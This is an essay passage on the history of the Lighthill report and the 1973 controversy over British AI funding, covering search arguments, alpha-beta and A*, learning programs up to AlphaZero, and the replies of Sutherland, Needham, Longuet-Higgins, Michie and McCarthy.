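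It is also unclear how long Lighthill thought a difficult science should have before people gave up on it. McCarthy (1990), in *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap*, recalled telling him in their televised debate that scientists had studied turbulence, the irregular motion of fluids, for a hundred years without fully understanding it. Lighthill, a leading expert on fluids, replied that it was time to give up on turbulence. According to McCarthy, the BBC left the exchange out of the broadcast. If McCarthy remembered it correctly, Lighthill was at least consistent, but his standard would have ended research in his own subject, which McCarthy says later made considerable advances.

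### A forecast made to the funder

Telling a research council that a kind of research will lose its funding can help to bring that about. Suppose a Council member with no opinion on robots reads Lighthill's forecast and then receives an application from a robotics group. The application now looks like a bad investment, so the member votes against it. The group loses staff and publishes less, and the next committee sees a weak record. Category B, which includes robotics, has lost prestige and money as Lighthill predicted, although nobody has shown that the rejected project was a poor one.

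Lighthill acknowledged that forecasting was especially controversial in a report to a body that could strongly influence the future of British AI. But he did not separate his scientific forecast from his financial one. He expected failure in the laboratory to reduce the field's prestige, and lower prestige to reduce its funding. Only the failure in the laboratory was a prediction about what the research would find, since the loss of prestige and funding depended on how people like his readers would react.

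Lam anticipated the objection that Lighthill's survey was partly self-fulfilling. He rejected it because Lighthill had forecast the future of AI research worldwide, and the SRC had no control over laboratories at MIT or Stanford. Michie answered that this was no comfort to British researchers, whose field could decline at home while it continued elsewhere.

Lam's point holds for the scientific part of the forecast, which anyone could test by watching the American laboratories, but not for the prediction about money in Britain, where Lighthill was advising the main funder. In 1986 *Machine Intelligence News* published an interview with him under a headline quoting his view that AI had developed "very much as I forecast". In the same interview, he spoke of damping down enthusiasm for cooperation between biologists and computer scientists. If that cooperation declined in Britain after 1973,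 the decline would not be independent evidence that he had been right.

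## The combinatorial explosion argument and its limits

Lighthill had many complaints about category B, but Sutherland, in the symposium by Lighthill and colleagues, found only one serious argument among them, the combinatorial explosion. Lighthill expected it to defeat any program that tried to handle a wide subject. His arithmetic correctly shows that a program cannot succeed by trying everything. But he also assumed that the knowledge a program uses instead has to come from people, and later programs showed that it does not.

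### The arithmetic

If a program has b options at each step and looks d steps ahead, there are bᵈ possible sequences. *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) gives about 35 as the average number of moves open to a chess player. Counting each player's turn as one move, a program that looks four moves ahead faces 35⁴ sequences, or about 1.5 million. Looking eight moves ahead raises the number to 35⁸, or about 2.3 trillion. A computer that checked a hundred million sequences a second would need more than six hours to choose a single move.

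A faster computer helps very little. With 35 possible moves at each turn, a tenfold speed-up lets it search only about 0.65 moves further ahead (log 10 / log 35). To look two moves further ahead, it would have to be 1,225 times as fast.

Lighthill framed the problem as the number of ways to group the items in a program's store of facts. A hundred facts form 161,700 groups of three, and a thousand facts form about 166 million. A program that has to find which few facts together answer a question therefore has much more to search through as its store grows. Lighthill thought the explosion also limited learning, and wrote that a program could improve at recognising words by hearing more speakers only if the vocabulary was exceedingly small.

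McCarthy objected that Lighthill treated the explosion as a fairly recent disappointment, when AI researchers had recognised it from the beginning. Published work supports him. In 1959 Arthur Samuel of IBM described a program that played draughts in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*. He estimated that exploring every path through the game would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of moves, which would take 10²¹ centuries at three billion choices a second. McCarthy did admit that some people had been briefly over-optimistic about general-purpose rules for guiding theorem provers, so Lighthill's criticism applied to some researchers. But hardly anyone was still defending blind search in 1972. Sutherland thought AI would be a dull subject if a computer could behave intelligently just by searching through possibilities.

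### What pruning saves

A chess program can often reject a move without examining every reply to it. Suppose it has found that move A leaves it with a position worth 5 points after the opponent's best reply. It then looks at move B, and the first reply it tries leaves it with only 3. The opponent can choose that reply or a stronger one, so move B is worth at most 3, and the program can reject it without checking the other replies.

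Alpha-beta pruning finds the same value for a position as a full search would. Marsland reports that the idea goes back to McCarthy's group at MIT in the 1950s.

How much work the rule saves depends on the order the program tries moves in. It may save nothing if the program always tries the worst move first. If the program always tries the best move first, it only has to score about twice as many final positions as a full search to half the depth. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved the exact number, which is 2 × 35⁴ − 1 for a search eight moves deep.

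| Moves ahead | Final positions, no pruning | Final positions, best case with alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 85,749 |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3 million |
| 10 | 2.8 quadrillion | 105 million |

In the best case, each extra move multiplies the work by about 6 (the square root of 35) instead of 35, so a tenfold speed-up adds about 1.3 moves. Programs can get fairly close to this by trying captures early, because a capture often refutes a bad move, and by retrying moves that have already refuted another line.

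Alpha-beta does not fit Lighthill's account well. He had written that only heuristic methods, meaning those that draw on stored human experience, had proved effective in problem solving. The alpha-beta rule contains no human experience of chess and works in any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. It does need a way to score the positions where the search stops, and in 1972 people wrote that scoring method.

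Marsland also describes *forward pruning*, a cruder way to shrink the search in which the program discards moves that merely look unpromising. It saves a lot of computation, but he considered most versions unreliable because the program may discard the best move.

McCarthy thought the main difficulty in chess was choosing what to examine. Lighthill had assumed that a chess program's heuristics were in its evaluation function, the formula that scores positions. McCarthy replied that the first chess programmers had made the same assumption and that experiments had proved them wrong. Programs usually went astray because they had not examined a line of play, and less often because they had misjudged the position at the end of one. Programmers had therefore turned to how programs select moves, often using simpler evaluation functions than before.

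In one of Marsland's examples of this kind of error, a program that searches eight moves ahead is about to lose its queen but can delay the loss by giving up pawns. Four pawn sacrifices and the four captures that answer them use up all eight moves, so the search ends before the loss and the program scores the queen as saved.

McCarthy gave no figures, and Marsland, writing in the 1980s, still called evaluation perhaps the most important part of a chess program, so the relative importance of selection and evaluation was open to dispute. McCarthy's stronger point was that nobody could have settled the question without building programs and watching them fail. That was category B research, and its findings about search applied well beyond chess.

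### The theorem Needham cited

Researchers in category B said they were looking for general principles about how to use heuristics, and Lighthill suspected that there were none. Needham agreed with Lighthill's main conclusions but pointed out that Hart, Nilsson and Raphael had already found one such principle, a theorem in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (1968). Lighthill had read work by Nilsson and Raphael, but his survey does not mention the theorem.

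The theorem concerns a search procedure called A* (pronounced "A star"). Suppose a program has to find the shortest route from one city to another. For each city it reaches, A* adds the length of the shortest route found so far to that city and an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. It always continues from the city with the smallest total. A natural estimate is the straight-line distance to the goal, since no route can be shorter than that.

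Suppose a route can begin with a 20 km road to a southern town that is 70 km from the goal in a straight line, or a 30 km road to a northern town that is 40 km from it. The totals are 90 and 70 km, so the program continues from the northern town, even though the southern one is nearer to the start. If it then finds a 45 km road from there to the goal, it has a complete route of 75 km. It can stop without checking any roads out of the southern town, because any route through that town must be at least 90 km long.

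Hart, Nilsson and Raphael proved that A* always finds the shortest route as long as its estimate of the remaining distance is never too high. If the program were about to accept a longer route, some city on the shortest route would still be unexplored. That city's estimated total could not exceed the length of the shortest route, so the program would have picked it first.

They also proved that if the estimates for different cities are consistent with one another, any other method that guarantees the shortest route and has no better information must examine every city that A* examines, apart from ties. A program with no information at all has to set every estimate to zero, so it searches outwards in order of distance from the start.

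The theorem shows that the correct way to use an estimate is the same whether the problem is about roads, telephone calls or circuit boards. It does not show that a program can do without human knowledge, because people supplied the straight-line rule. Needham did not expect many more discoveries like this theorem, but he thought it wrong to deny that there were any.

### The quarrel over "heuristic"

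The theorem also bears on a dispute over the meaning of "heuristic". McCarthy called Lighthill's narrow use of the word non-standard, because researchers normally used it for any device that reduces the combinatorial explosion. Needham described heuristics as guesses about where to look that are usually sensible but not provably right, such as looking for a letter from the SRC in the file marked "SRC".

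Lighthill's meaning of "heuristic" had some precedent in Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, who wrote that the heuristic approach typically uses special knowledge about the problem. But Lighthill went further and made human origin part of the definition, so that any finding that programs need heuristics is by definition a finding that they need human experience. Under McCarthy's definition, researchers can still investigate where a heuristic comes from.

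Lighthill also exaggerated how much people had to supply. He wrote that a path-finding program needs stored human estimates of how near each point is to the goal. Doran and Michie did have to give their Graph Traverser an evaluation function, and without a useful one its strategy was no better than a systematic search. But an evaluation function is a rule, not a list of stored values. With A*, a one-line geometric formula gives an estimate for every city on the map, including cities that nobody had in mind when writing it.

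Lighthill's critics objected more to his wording than to his substance. Sutherland accepted that there was no solution in sight for getting a program to create its own heuristics. McCarthy said that most AI researchers did not expect much progress on acquiring knowledge automatically until they had better ways of representing it. The evidence available in 1972 supported Lighthill's claim that people were supplying most of the knowledge. He had much less reason to treat this as a lasting obstacle, especially since one program had begun to get round it more than a decade earlier.

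### From Samuel to AlphaZero

Samuel's draughts program looked a few moves ahead and scored each position with a weighted sum of measurable features, such as how the two sides' pieces were placed. The program set the weights itself. After each move, it compared its original score for a position with the score it got by looking further ahead. If the second score was higher, the features that had counted in the position's favour had probably deserved more weight, so the program increased their weights.

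The program also played against itself, with one copy changing its formula during the game and the other keeping its formula fixed. When the changing copy won, the other took over its formula. Samuel reported that a computer could learn, in eight to ten hours of machine time, to play better than the person who had written the program.

This was a partial exception to Lighthill's rule. The program used 16 features at a time from a list of 38 that Samuel had written, and he set the value of being ahead in pieces by hand. He had wanted the program to invent its own features but knew of no satisfactory way to do it. He had also tried abstract scoring schemes that ignored the usual ideas of draughts, but none of them worked. However, he had come across some of the features on the list more or less by accident, and these had little to do with what draughts players believed.

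Samuel's name does not appear in Lighthill's acknowledgements. Lighthill remarked that people did not then consider learning programs applicable to chess. That was fair for chess in 1972, but draughts would have been a better test of whether a program could improve its own judgement.

Programs did not find useful features for themselves until the 1990s. Gerald Tesauro's *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995) described a backgammon program that scored positions with a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. The combinatorial explosion is particularly bad in backgammon. Two dice can give 21 different rolls, each with about 20 legal moves, so b is over 400, and a tenfold speed-up lets a program search less than 0.4 of a turn further ahead.

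TD-Gammon began with random weights and played against itself. After every turn, it adjusted the network to bring its previous prediction of the result closer to its new one, and at the end of the game it used the actual result instead of a new prediction. At first it played so badly that a game could last thousands of turns, while games between people usually last 50 or 60.

In one set of experiments, the network received only the number of pieces at each place on the board. After 200,000 games, the best version played at a strong intermediate level, about as well as an earlier program that Tesauro had trained on experts' games and hand-made features. In the network's weights, he found patterns that roughly matched features an expert might have designed. Samuel had been unable to get his program to develop such features itself.

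Tesauro then added the hand-made features, and the network improved greatly. A later version lost a 40-game session to former world champion Bill Robertie by one point. So human knowledge still helped at the top level, but it was not always reliable. Tesauro noted that backgammon experts had abandoned many beliefs that nearly all of them once held, and Robertie thought the program had found some strategies that improved on the best players' usual play.

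DeepMind's AlphaZero did not use the hand-made features. Its programmers gave it the rules of chess and a general learning method, and it started from random play. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) reports that it needed about 20 million training games to beat Stockfish, then the best available chess program.

AlphaZero's network evaluates positions and also suggests which moves to examine, which McCarthy had said mattered more. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish examined 70 million. If both programs had used perfect alpha-beta pruning, that difference in speed would have made AlphaZero's search nearly four moves shallower. AlphaZero won anyway because it concentrated its search on better lines.

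Lighthill argued that a program could escape the combinatorial explosion only if people stored in it what they knew about the particular problem. AlphaZero's designers did not have to know how to play chess well. They did design the network and the training, so in a sense the intelligence was still human, but that is a different claim from Lighthill's.

*Learning to Play* (2026) explains that scientists never found successful heuristics for Go, so programs had to learn them, at first from records of games and eventually from self-play. It credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a method can be both general and strong, but notes that hand-written, game-specific methods had also worked well in chess and shogi.

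Programmers have since combined the two traditions. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to score positions and kept the alpha-beta search around it. The approach has also been used outside games. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, adapted AlphaZero's method to search for mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Theorem proving was one of the fields Lighthill thought the explosion had damaged most. By 2026 success on a hard search problem often depended on whether a program could get enough useful practice, and much less often on whether an expert could write down the right rules.

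### What the explosion still rules out

Machine learning has not removed the combinatorial explosion. Even with perfect ordering, an alpha-beta search 16 moves deep has to score about 4.5 trillion chess positions. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael's theorem sets a similar limit on any search that must guarantee the shortest path without better information. A program with a learned evaluation avoids these limits by giving up the guarantee. AlphaZero plays chess better than any person, but its evaluations are still estimates, and it has not worked out whether White can force a win.

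Learning also requires a problem with patterns that can be learned. On the road map, a city's position gives some information about how far away the goal is, so an estimate can shorten the search. A combination lock with six digits has a million possible codes, and on a good lock, trying a wrong code rules out only that code. A program could practise on such locks for years without getting better at guessing the code of the next one. Lighthill's pessimism about search was justified for problems like this, and no amount of training will make them easier.

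Lighthill's observation that successful programs use detailed knowledge of one subject has also held up better than his explanation of it. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go with the same method, but it had to train for each game separately. Its knowledge was still specific to each game, although it came from practice rather than from experts.

That practice was unusually easy to arrange. A computer can play chess against itself quickly and without risk, the rules are exact, and everyone agrees who won. In 1959, Samuel listed definite, known rules among his reasons for choosing a game, and he added that many economically important problems lacked them.

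## How AI researchers replied

Lighthill's critics could answer him most exactly on search, but they wrote little about it. They objected more to his account of what category B was for. The SRC printed four comments on his survey in the symposium by Lighthill and colleagues, and over the next year or so the argument spread to letters, a newsletter, television and an academic journal. Sutherland, Longuet-Higgins and Michie all wanted to save some of category B, but they disagreed in front of their funder about what to save. Needham mostly sided with Lighthill.

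### Sutherland: B for basic

Sutherland's comment is dated August 1972, a month after Lighthill's survey. He accepted Lighthill's three categories and agreed that good automation and good models of the brain deserved funding. But he redefined category B as "basic" research, with its own aim of finding out what mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour, describing them formally and working out the principles behind them. He pointed out that Lighthill had given no reason why this was not worth doing.

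Human short-term memory illustrates how Sutherland separated basic research from category C. People can hold only about seven items in short-term memory. A psychologist who models human thought has to build that limit, and the mistakes it causes, into the program. A researcher in basic AI can ignore it as an accident of how the brain is made. By this test, Sutherland wrote, all the work at Edinburgh belonged in A or B, although he had seen a statement that one group there worked in C. The published survey mentions no such group, so he was probably answering the pages on British research that the SRC withheld. The group was presumably Longuet-Higgins's, and Sutherland had moved it from a category Lighthill approved of to one Lighthill didn't approve of.

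Lighthill had written that category B relied heavily on ideas from the other two. Sutherland thought nearly all the ideas had gone from category B to the others. Researchers in basic AI had developed list processing, backtracking and ways of storing knowledge as procedures, and psychologists had adopted their ideas about how people link concepts in memory. He acknowledged that psychology had also contributed ideas, since psychologists had described how people use shadows and symmetry to interpret a scene before anyone wrote a program that did so.

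He also argued that students needed to learn AI young, as they do mathematics, and that basic research was where they could learn it. An engineer who must deliver a working product has no time for general questions, and the specialised problems of one industry make poor teaching examples. If the SRC stopped funding basic research, categories A and C would run out of trained recruits.

Sutherland gave a better defence of robots than any Lighthill had considered. He argued that a researcher who types in a description of a scene has already done most of the seeing for the machine, so only a machine with its own camera shows what seeing involves. For example, when a program has to find a wooden block in a photograph, noise hides some of the block's edges and creates lines where there are none. The program therefore cannot find the lines first, then the surfaces, then the solid. It has to use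 information about solids at every stage. If the most plausible block has an edge where the program found no line, the program searches that part of the picture again for fainter evidence. Lighthill had counted the difficulty of telling everyday objects apart as a failure of robot research, but Sutherland counted its discovery as one of the research's results.

Sutherland was less convincing about the pace of progress. He rightly said that SHRDLU was not an isolated success, because Winograd had drawn on ten years of earlier work, including the programming language PLANNER, which was mainly Carl Hewitt's. He cited a newer language, CONNIVER, as evidence that the field had kept advancing since then. PLANNER let a program backtrack when a procedure failed. CONNIVER also let it examine why the procedure had failed and use the reason to choose the next one. This was a real improvement in programming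 tools, but he gave no example of a program that handled a wide subject as well as SHRDLU handled blocks, the kind of program Lighthill had doubted anyone could write.

Sutherland wrote that there was "little first class work on basic AI in progress in Britain", and that much of the British work was about seven years behind the three main American laboratories, with little sign of catching up. He also complained that Edinburgh's postgraduate course relied too much on conventional mathematics and logic. This complaint was his own, not that of the SRC's computing panel, which favoured machine intelligence. He advised against spending a large sum such as £1,000,000 at once, because there were too few good people to spend it on.

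He proposed a slower approach. He wanted the SRC to send young researchers to the United States, above all to Minsky's laboratory at MIT, and to bring some Americans over. It should also give five to seven years of support to anyone in Britain capable of a real contribution, and provide a PDP-10, because without one visitors could not run their programs and returning students could not continue their work. He also suggested taking basic AI away from the Engineering Board and giving all three categories to a new panel under the Science Board. He added that he was not an expert in AI.

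### Needham against the label

Much of Sutherland's case rested on what basic AI had contributed to other subjects. Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, disputed almost every contribution on Sutherland's list. He argued that backtracking was a very old technique. Programmers, he said, had been storing procedures in place of data for nearly as long as they had been programming, since a table can hold the address of a program that computes a value instead of the value itself. He called list processing "excellent for rich people with complicated programs to write".

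Sutherland had also presented it as a recent insight that a program cannot finish analysing a sentence's grammar before it starts on the meaning. Needham had first met that idea sixteen years earlier, and it was not new then. He made a similar point about the AI slogan "heterarchy not hierarchy", which Lighthill had quoted with approval. The slogan means that the parts of a system should be able to call on one another freely instead of passing everything through a chain of command. Needham had come across the same lesson in library automation in the mid-1950s, in classification in the early 1960s and in computer filing systems a few years later.

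He did credit AI researchers with packaging these techniques attractively in programming languages, but he understated the value of that work, since a language anyone can use does much more good than a trick known to a few specialists. His objection still damages the argument from side effects, because a funder who wants better programming languages can pay for research on programming languages.

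Needham thought his colleagues had also been unfair to machine translation. It had failed as a technology, but the people working on it had learned to write exact rules instead of vague descriptions and had studied how to shorten searches through large stores of meanings. AI researchers had later found these lessons useful and mistaken them for AI inventions.

The remaining question was whether any research lay between studying intelligent behaviour in people and making machines do useful work. Needham thought the debate would turn into sterile philosophy unless people accepted that there was such a middle ground, where the aim was to make machines do "complicated and useless things". He called artificial intelligence a "rather pernicious label" for a very mixed set of activities. He wanted the SRC to have no policy on AI, because deciding that AI was bad would penalise sound projects and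 deciding that it was good would waste a great deal of money.

This was sensible advice for projects with a clear use. It was less helpful for general research between computing and psychology, because no SRC committee had known how to judge such work. Without a policy, each application would go to specialists who had no particular reason to support it.

### Longuet-Higgins and cognitive science

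Longuet-Higgins, who still worked in the same School as Michie, began by praising Lighthill for asking what AI was for. He then attacked the computing panel's recommendation, which was Michie's best official support. The panel had put computational logic, picture processing, robots and several other subjects under "machine intelligence" because none of them seemed to require the study of human thought or perception. Longuet-Higgins replied that, by that test, the SRC might as well include analytical geometry.

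He wanted the SRC to judge technological projects in AI like other development work, by what they would achieve, what they would cost and how likely they were to succeed. He accepted Lighthill's doubts about robots as technology. He thought the real justification for AI was scientific, because it could show something about the human mind.

Longuet-Higgins disagreed with Lighthill on one point here. He thought Lighthill cared too much about the brain's hardware and too little about its software. An engineer can open a computer and inspect its circuits, but explaining what the computer is doing also requires knowing the logic of its programs. Psychologists ask equivalent questions about people, and Longuet-Higgins thought they could answer them well enough only by writing their theories as computer programs. Vague wording can hide the gaps in a written theory of how people understand sentences,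 whereas a program with the same gaps breaks down when someone runs it. He predicted that for some time the most valuable AI would consist of programs that expressed theories of abilities such as language and vision, rather than mathematical models of the brain.

Running a program exposes an incomplete theory, but it doesn't show that people's minds work the same way, since two quite different programs can give the same answers. Longuet-Higgins wrote that such theories were open to "direct and immediate test", but running the program immediately tests only whether the theory works at all. Lighthill was right to insist on the slower test of comparing the program with what people do, including their errors and the time they take.

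Longuet-Higgins proposed the name "cognitive sciences" for the sciences that this work would enrich, which he grouped as mathematical, linguistic, psychological and physiological. He then suggested that the singular "cognitive science" might be better, because ultimately no one could study any of them in isolation. He also had some sympathy for Sutherland's version of category B. He thought that finding a theorem, planning a chess strategy and reading an aunt's handwriting all seemed to need the same skill of rapidly combining a wide range of knowledge, and that someone ought to study it. Automation might go ahead without cognitive science, but he feared that the result would harm society.

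### Michie and the wind tunnel

Michie's comment cites an article he published in *Nature* on 23 February 1973, so he was still working on the comment about six months after Sutherland had finished his. He suggested that Lighthill saw automation as growing out of control theory, brain modelling out of neurobiology, and robots out of science fiction. He proposed replacing "building robots" with "Intelligence Theory", an attempt to set out the design principles of intelligent systems, whether in factories or in brains.

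Michie treated a robot as test equipment and compared it to a wind tunnel, in which engineers blow air over a model wing to check their ideas about flight. Aerodynamics, the theory they share, links aircraft design with the study of birds, and building wind tunnels is a way to test that theory. The comparison suited Lighthill, who had made his name in fluid dynamics and run the government's aeronautical research centre.

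Engineers who used wind tunnels already had equations for how air moves, but Michie admitted that the equivalent science for AI was "at a primitive stage". He listed its results so far, including theorems about guided search, ways of dividing a problem into smaller ones and programs that formed concepts from examples. These were respectable, but a sceptic could still see them as only a collection of techniques. Needham, who knew the best of the theorems, doubted that there were many more to find.

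Michie thought researchers should choose their own problems, because picking the right one at the right moment was part of the skill. He thought funders should judge them by whether they advanced computer programming and produced more expressive languages. This standard was checkable, but it meant justifying AI by its by-products, an argument Needham had just rejected.

His main request was for the DEC-10. He wrote that telling AI researchers to make do with general scientific software was like telling plasma physicists to borrow accelerators from particle physicists. He found it embarrassing that British researchers had to import an American machine, and he proposed a development programme, at full speed by about 1977, to provide the same facilities on British computers. Its engineers would connect British machines to the American research network, make them imitate American machines and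 keep a shared library of the latest programs. The DEC-10 would have to come first, because the designers of the new facilities would need to know the American software well.

Michie praised Sutherland's analysis but objected to two points. He wanted the machine side of AI to stay with the Engineering Board, and he said that someone should vigorously challenge the claim that British AI was in a bad way. As the founder of the oldest British group, he thought it improper to do so himself. He referred readers to a favourable outside assessment of his unit by Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute, which was not printed in the symposium but was available from the School at Edinburgh.

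### Four replies to one funder

All four commentators worked at British universities, where the SRC was the main source of research money, and each man's idea of what mattered in AI was close to his own work. Sutherland, a psychologist, wanted a panel under the Science Board, which already dealt with psychology. Longuet-Higgins, who ran a unit for theoretical psychology, wanted programs that expressed psychological theories. Michie wanted machine intelligence, a large computer and a software programme. Needham, whose laboratory did general computing research, wanted no special treatment for AI. People tend to work on what they already think important, so self-interest is not the only explanation, but a Council member could easily have read the comments as four bids for the same budget.

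The order in which the contributors wrote made the division worse. Sutherland answered Lighthill, and then the other three commented on both. Needham agreed with Lighthill, so he wrote mostly about Sutherland's reply. Longuet-Higgins used part of his comment to discredit the computing panel, and Michie added a section correcting Sutherland. The collection has no joint statement of what the SRC should protect.

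Some of the disagreements partly supported Lighthill, who had argued that automation and brain research were distinct enough to be funded separately. Michie agreed with him on the administrative question. He objected to Sutherland's single panel and recommended that the SRC "make separate provision" for the machine side and the psychological side under different boards, because some computer scientists knew no psychology and some psychologists knew no computing. He still believed that one theory connected the two sides.

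Sutherland's defence did more harm to Edinburgh. The SRC had removed Lighthill's remarks on particular British research, so the harshest published judgement of British AI came from Sutherland, who had argued hardest for the subject. He offered his figure of seven years as a reason to buy the PDP-10 and train people, but someone who wanted to save money could take it as a reason not to invest in a group so far behind. They could do so without accepting any of Lighthill's arguments about category B.

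Four matching replies might not have persuaded the SRC either. Lighthill had already warned about scientists who hid their disagreements to protect their funding, and matching replies would have looked like an example of this. The defenders gave him the debate he had asked for, but they had no common position on the few things the SRC had to decide. Only Sutherland and Michie argued for the DEC-10, and they agreed on little about who should pay for the research it would serve.

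### Letters, a newsletter and a television debate

Michie had already taken his case beyond the SRC with "Machine intelligence in the bicycle shed", which appeared in *New Scientist* the day before the *Nature* article. American researchers joined in after the symposium came out. Agar found a letter to Flowers dated 16 May 1973 from Nilsson and ten others at the Stanford Research Institute, Stanford, MIT and the University of Southern California, and another dated 1 June from Charles Rosen, also of the Stanford Research Institute. They had a stake in AI's reputation but did not depend on the SRC, and Lighthill had never asked for Nilsson's opinion. Their letters reached Flowers about fourteen months after Lighthill's report did.

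A letter of December 1973 shows how hard it was to argue within Lighthill's categories. Its writer, Rutovitz, cited a planned American "crawler" for exploring Mars as a practical example of category B. But Lighthill had already listed the exploration of hostile environments, including space, under category A, so he could have accepted the example without changing his mind about B.

British researchers also wrote for one another. In July 1973 the newsletter of the AISB, the society that had grown out of Clowes's study group, published comments on the report by its former editor, Pat Hayes. The same issue carried a spoof, "The Darkvale Report on Applied Mathematics", from a "Serendipity Resources Council". Its supposed author, Sir Gorgam Darkvale, Caucasian Professor of Divinity at the University of Grantabury, was a theologian passing judgement on Lighthill's own subject. Alonso, who has written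 the society's early history, considers these two pieces the best reflection on the affair. Most of their readers, though, worked in AI or were interested in it, and did not need to be won over.

The televised debate reached a much wider audience. The BBC recorded it in the lecture theatre of the Royal Institution in London for a series called *Controversy*. According to Cole (2017), demonstrators used the set for protests more than once, and people challenged scientific authority. In the programme on AI, titled "The General Purpose Robot is a Mirage", Lighthill argued for that proposition against Michie, McCarthy and Gregory.

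The sources disagree about the date of the debate. *BBC TV* (2017), the University of Edinburgh AIAI page that hosts the recording, gives June 1973. *Lighthill, 1972-1973*, a Bodleian Libraries catalogue entry for the papers of the computer pioneer Christopher Strachey, gives July and records that Strachey attended. McCarthy's notes for the debate are in a computer file dated 22 June. If he wrote them beforehand, the recording took place in late June or July.

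The debate's title suited Lighthill because it concerned the general-purpose machine, the goal that AI researchers were furthest from reaching. McCarthy planned to defend something else. In his *Outline of Debate Presentation* he wrote that he could refute Lighthill by showing that there were real questions about intellectual mechanisms and that experiments could help answer them. His examples included how a program should represent the objects in a scene, the laws of motion or another person's state of mind. Both men could have been right, since a general-purpose robot might have been out of reach for decades while the study of such questions was still worth funding.

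McCarthy also prepared some sharper remarks. He borrowed a Soviet computer scientist's saying that chess is the drosophila of AI, a reference to the fruit fly that geneticists study because it breeds quickly and is easy to keep. He planned to ask whether Lighthill would prefer to do genetics on elephants. Lighthill had suggested that men build robots because they cannot give birth, and McCarthy planned to reply that it might be more fruitful to psychoanalyse the decision to have a hydrodynamicist review AI. He thought British groups were doing well given their weak computers, a kinder judgement than Sutherland's.

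McCarthy later recalled that Lighthill had been ready in the debate to give up on turbulence, a central problem in Lighthill's own field. A letter that McCarthy (1974) sent to the BBC producer, Dominic Flessati, months after the recording supports the gist of this in milder words. According to the letter, Lighthill said that hydrodynamics was "also to some extent played out", and McCarthy retorted that he did not identify the field of AI with his own career. The BBC broadcast the retort but cut Lighthill's remark, so viewers missed the joke. McCarthy minded the cut because a physicist could have used the remark to judge how pessimistic Lighthill was in general. Otherwise he called the editing fair and thought the shortened version was an improvement on the whole, so the BBC is not to blame for the impression the debate left.

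The debate was about whether the general-purpose robot was a mirage, and settling that would not have told the SRC whether to pay for research on vision or programming languages, or whether to buy the DEC-10. Nor had anyone agreed how long a fair trial of AI should last. McCarthy wrote in his notes that intelligent machines might take a long time and that 25 years was too soon to declare failure, but he did not say when failure could be declared. Lighthill had declined to look beyond the end of the century, so a funder who accepted both positions would still not have known when to stop funding the research.

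### McCarthy's review

McCarthy set out his position properly in a 1974 review for the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. He repeated his complaint that Lighthill's three categories left out what should be the field's main scientific activity, the study of problem solving itself. Sutherland and Michie had made similar claims, but McCarthy gave a reason to think that such a subject exists. He argued that how to solve a problem depends more on the problem than on the solver. Chess seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors, and any solver has to pick out the few relevant facts from everything it knows.

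This is a better answer to Lighthill than a list of by-products, because it explains why engineers and psychologists might need the same theory. But it can be overstated. Human players and chess programs both look ahead, but a person considers a few promising lines while a program may examine a vast number of positions. What they share may therefore be too general to help engineers or psychologists much.

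McCarthy conceded that AI's contribution to practical applications, though significant, was mostly peripheral to its central ideas. AI researchers had been the first to propose time-sharing, which lets several people use a computer at once, and had developed ideas in the language LISP that other languages adopted. But people with no interest in AI might have thought of these things too, as Needham had argued. The chemistry program DENDRAL was an exception, because its methods were specifically those of AI.

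He thought AI had done little for the study of nerve cells beyond showing that some theories could not work. His example was the psychologist Donald Hebb's proposal that learning builds groups of cells that act together. Twenty years of trying to make machines learn suggested that such groups would not learn much without further organisation. He thought psychology had gained more, because its researchers had begun to explain behaviour by complex internal structures that nobody could observe directly, which behaviourism had not allowed.

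The automatic landing system Lighthill discussed did not need AI, but McCarthy argued that a machine landing on an unprepared dirt strip would. Like a pilot, it would have to find the strip by sight, tell it from a road, and avoid potholes and cows. He said a car driving itself in traffic would also need AI, and that AI was not nearly ready for that.

In the last part of his review, headed "Did We Deserve It?", McCarthy comes close to saying yes on several points. He wrote that much AI research had the "look ma, no hands" disease. Someone got a computer to do something new for a computer and published a paper announcing it, often without a coherent explanation of how the program worked. He cited an AI newsletter that printed the scores of computer chess games as if the players had been people. It did not explain why a program had missed the right move, what kind of position had defeated it,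 or how a later program might recognise such positions.

Lighthill could have cited this criticism in his favor, since it means that many of the field's demonstrations were not evidence for any general principle. But McCarthy concluded that there should be more and better research of the kind Lighthill proposed to let decline, with experiments designed to test ideas about intelligence instead of to impress people.

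He also complained about researchers who worked only on theories they could already express mathematically. One result was that people had mistaken perception for sorting. A program can sort pictures by whether they show a cup, but describing a scene, such as a cup lying on its side behind a book, is closer to what seeing involves and much harder to put into equations.

McCarthy's third criticism was of people who invented a general scheme and believed that it could solve any problem once someone supplied the necessary knowledge. Two such schemes, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's General Problem Solver and the language PLANNER, had led to published predictions about what computers would do and by when. The predictions were wrong, and he asked the inventors' successors to state their hopes more cautiously. Lighthill had also complained about wild predictions. Sutherland had presented PLANNER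 as one of basic AI's achievements, and it could well have been that and still have led to a bad forecast.

Finally, McCarthy noted that no one had written a comprehensive review of AI, probably because its researchers were confused about what their main approaches and achievements were. This partly excuses Lighthill, who had two months to understand a field whose own members could not have given him a reliable overview. McCarthy judged that AI had been "only moderately successful", progressing faster than most social sciences but slower than many physical ones. He published his reply about two years after Lighthill had reported to Flowers, in a journal that few people outside AI had reason to read.

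## What changed in funding after 1973, and how much the report caused

By the time McCarthy's review came out in 1974, the SRC and the University of Edinburgh had already made several of the decisions that people later blamed on Lighthill. No single order cut off the funding, and Michie, Howe and Alonso don't give the SRC's total spending on AI for any year. They describe a cancelled project, a reorganised department, a small staff and some new committees, and they disagree about how bad the effects were.

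### The robot, the computer and the new panel

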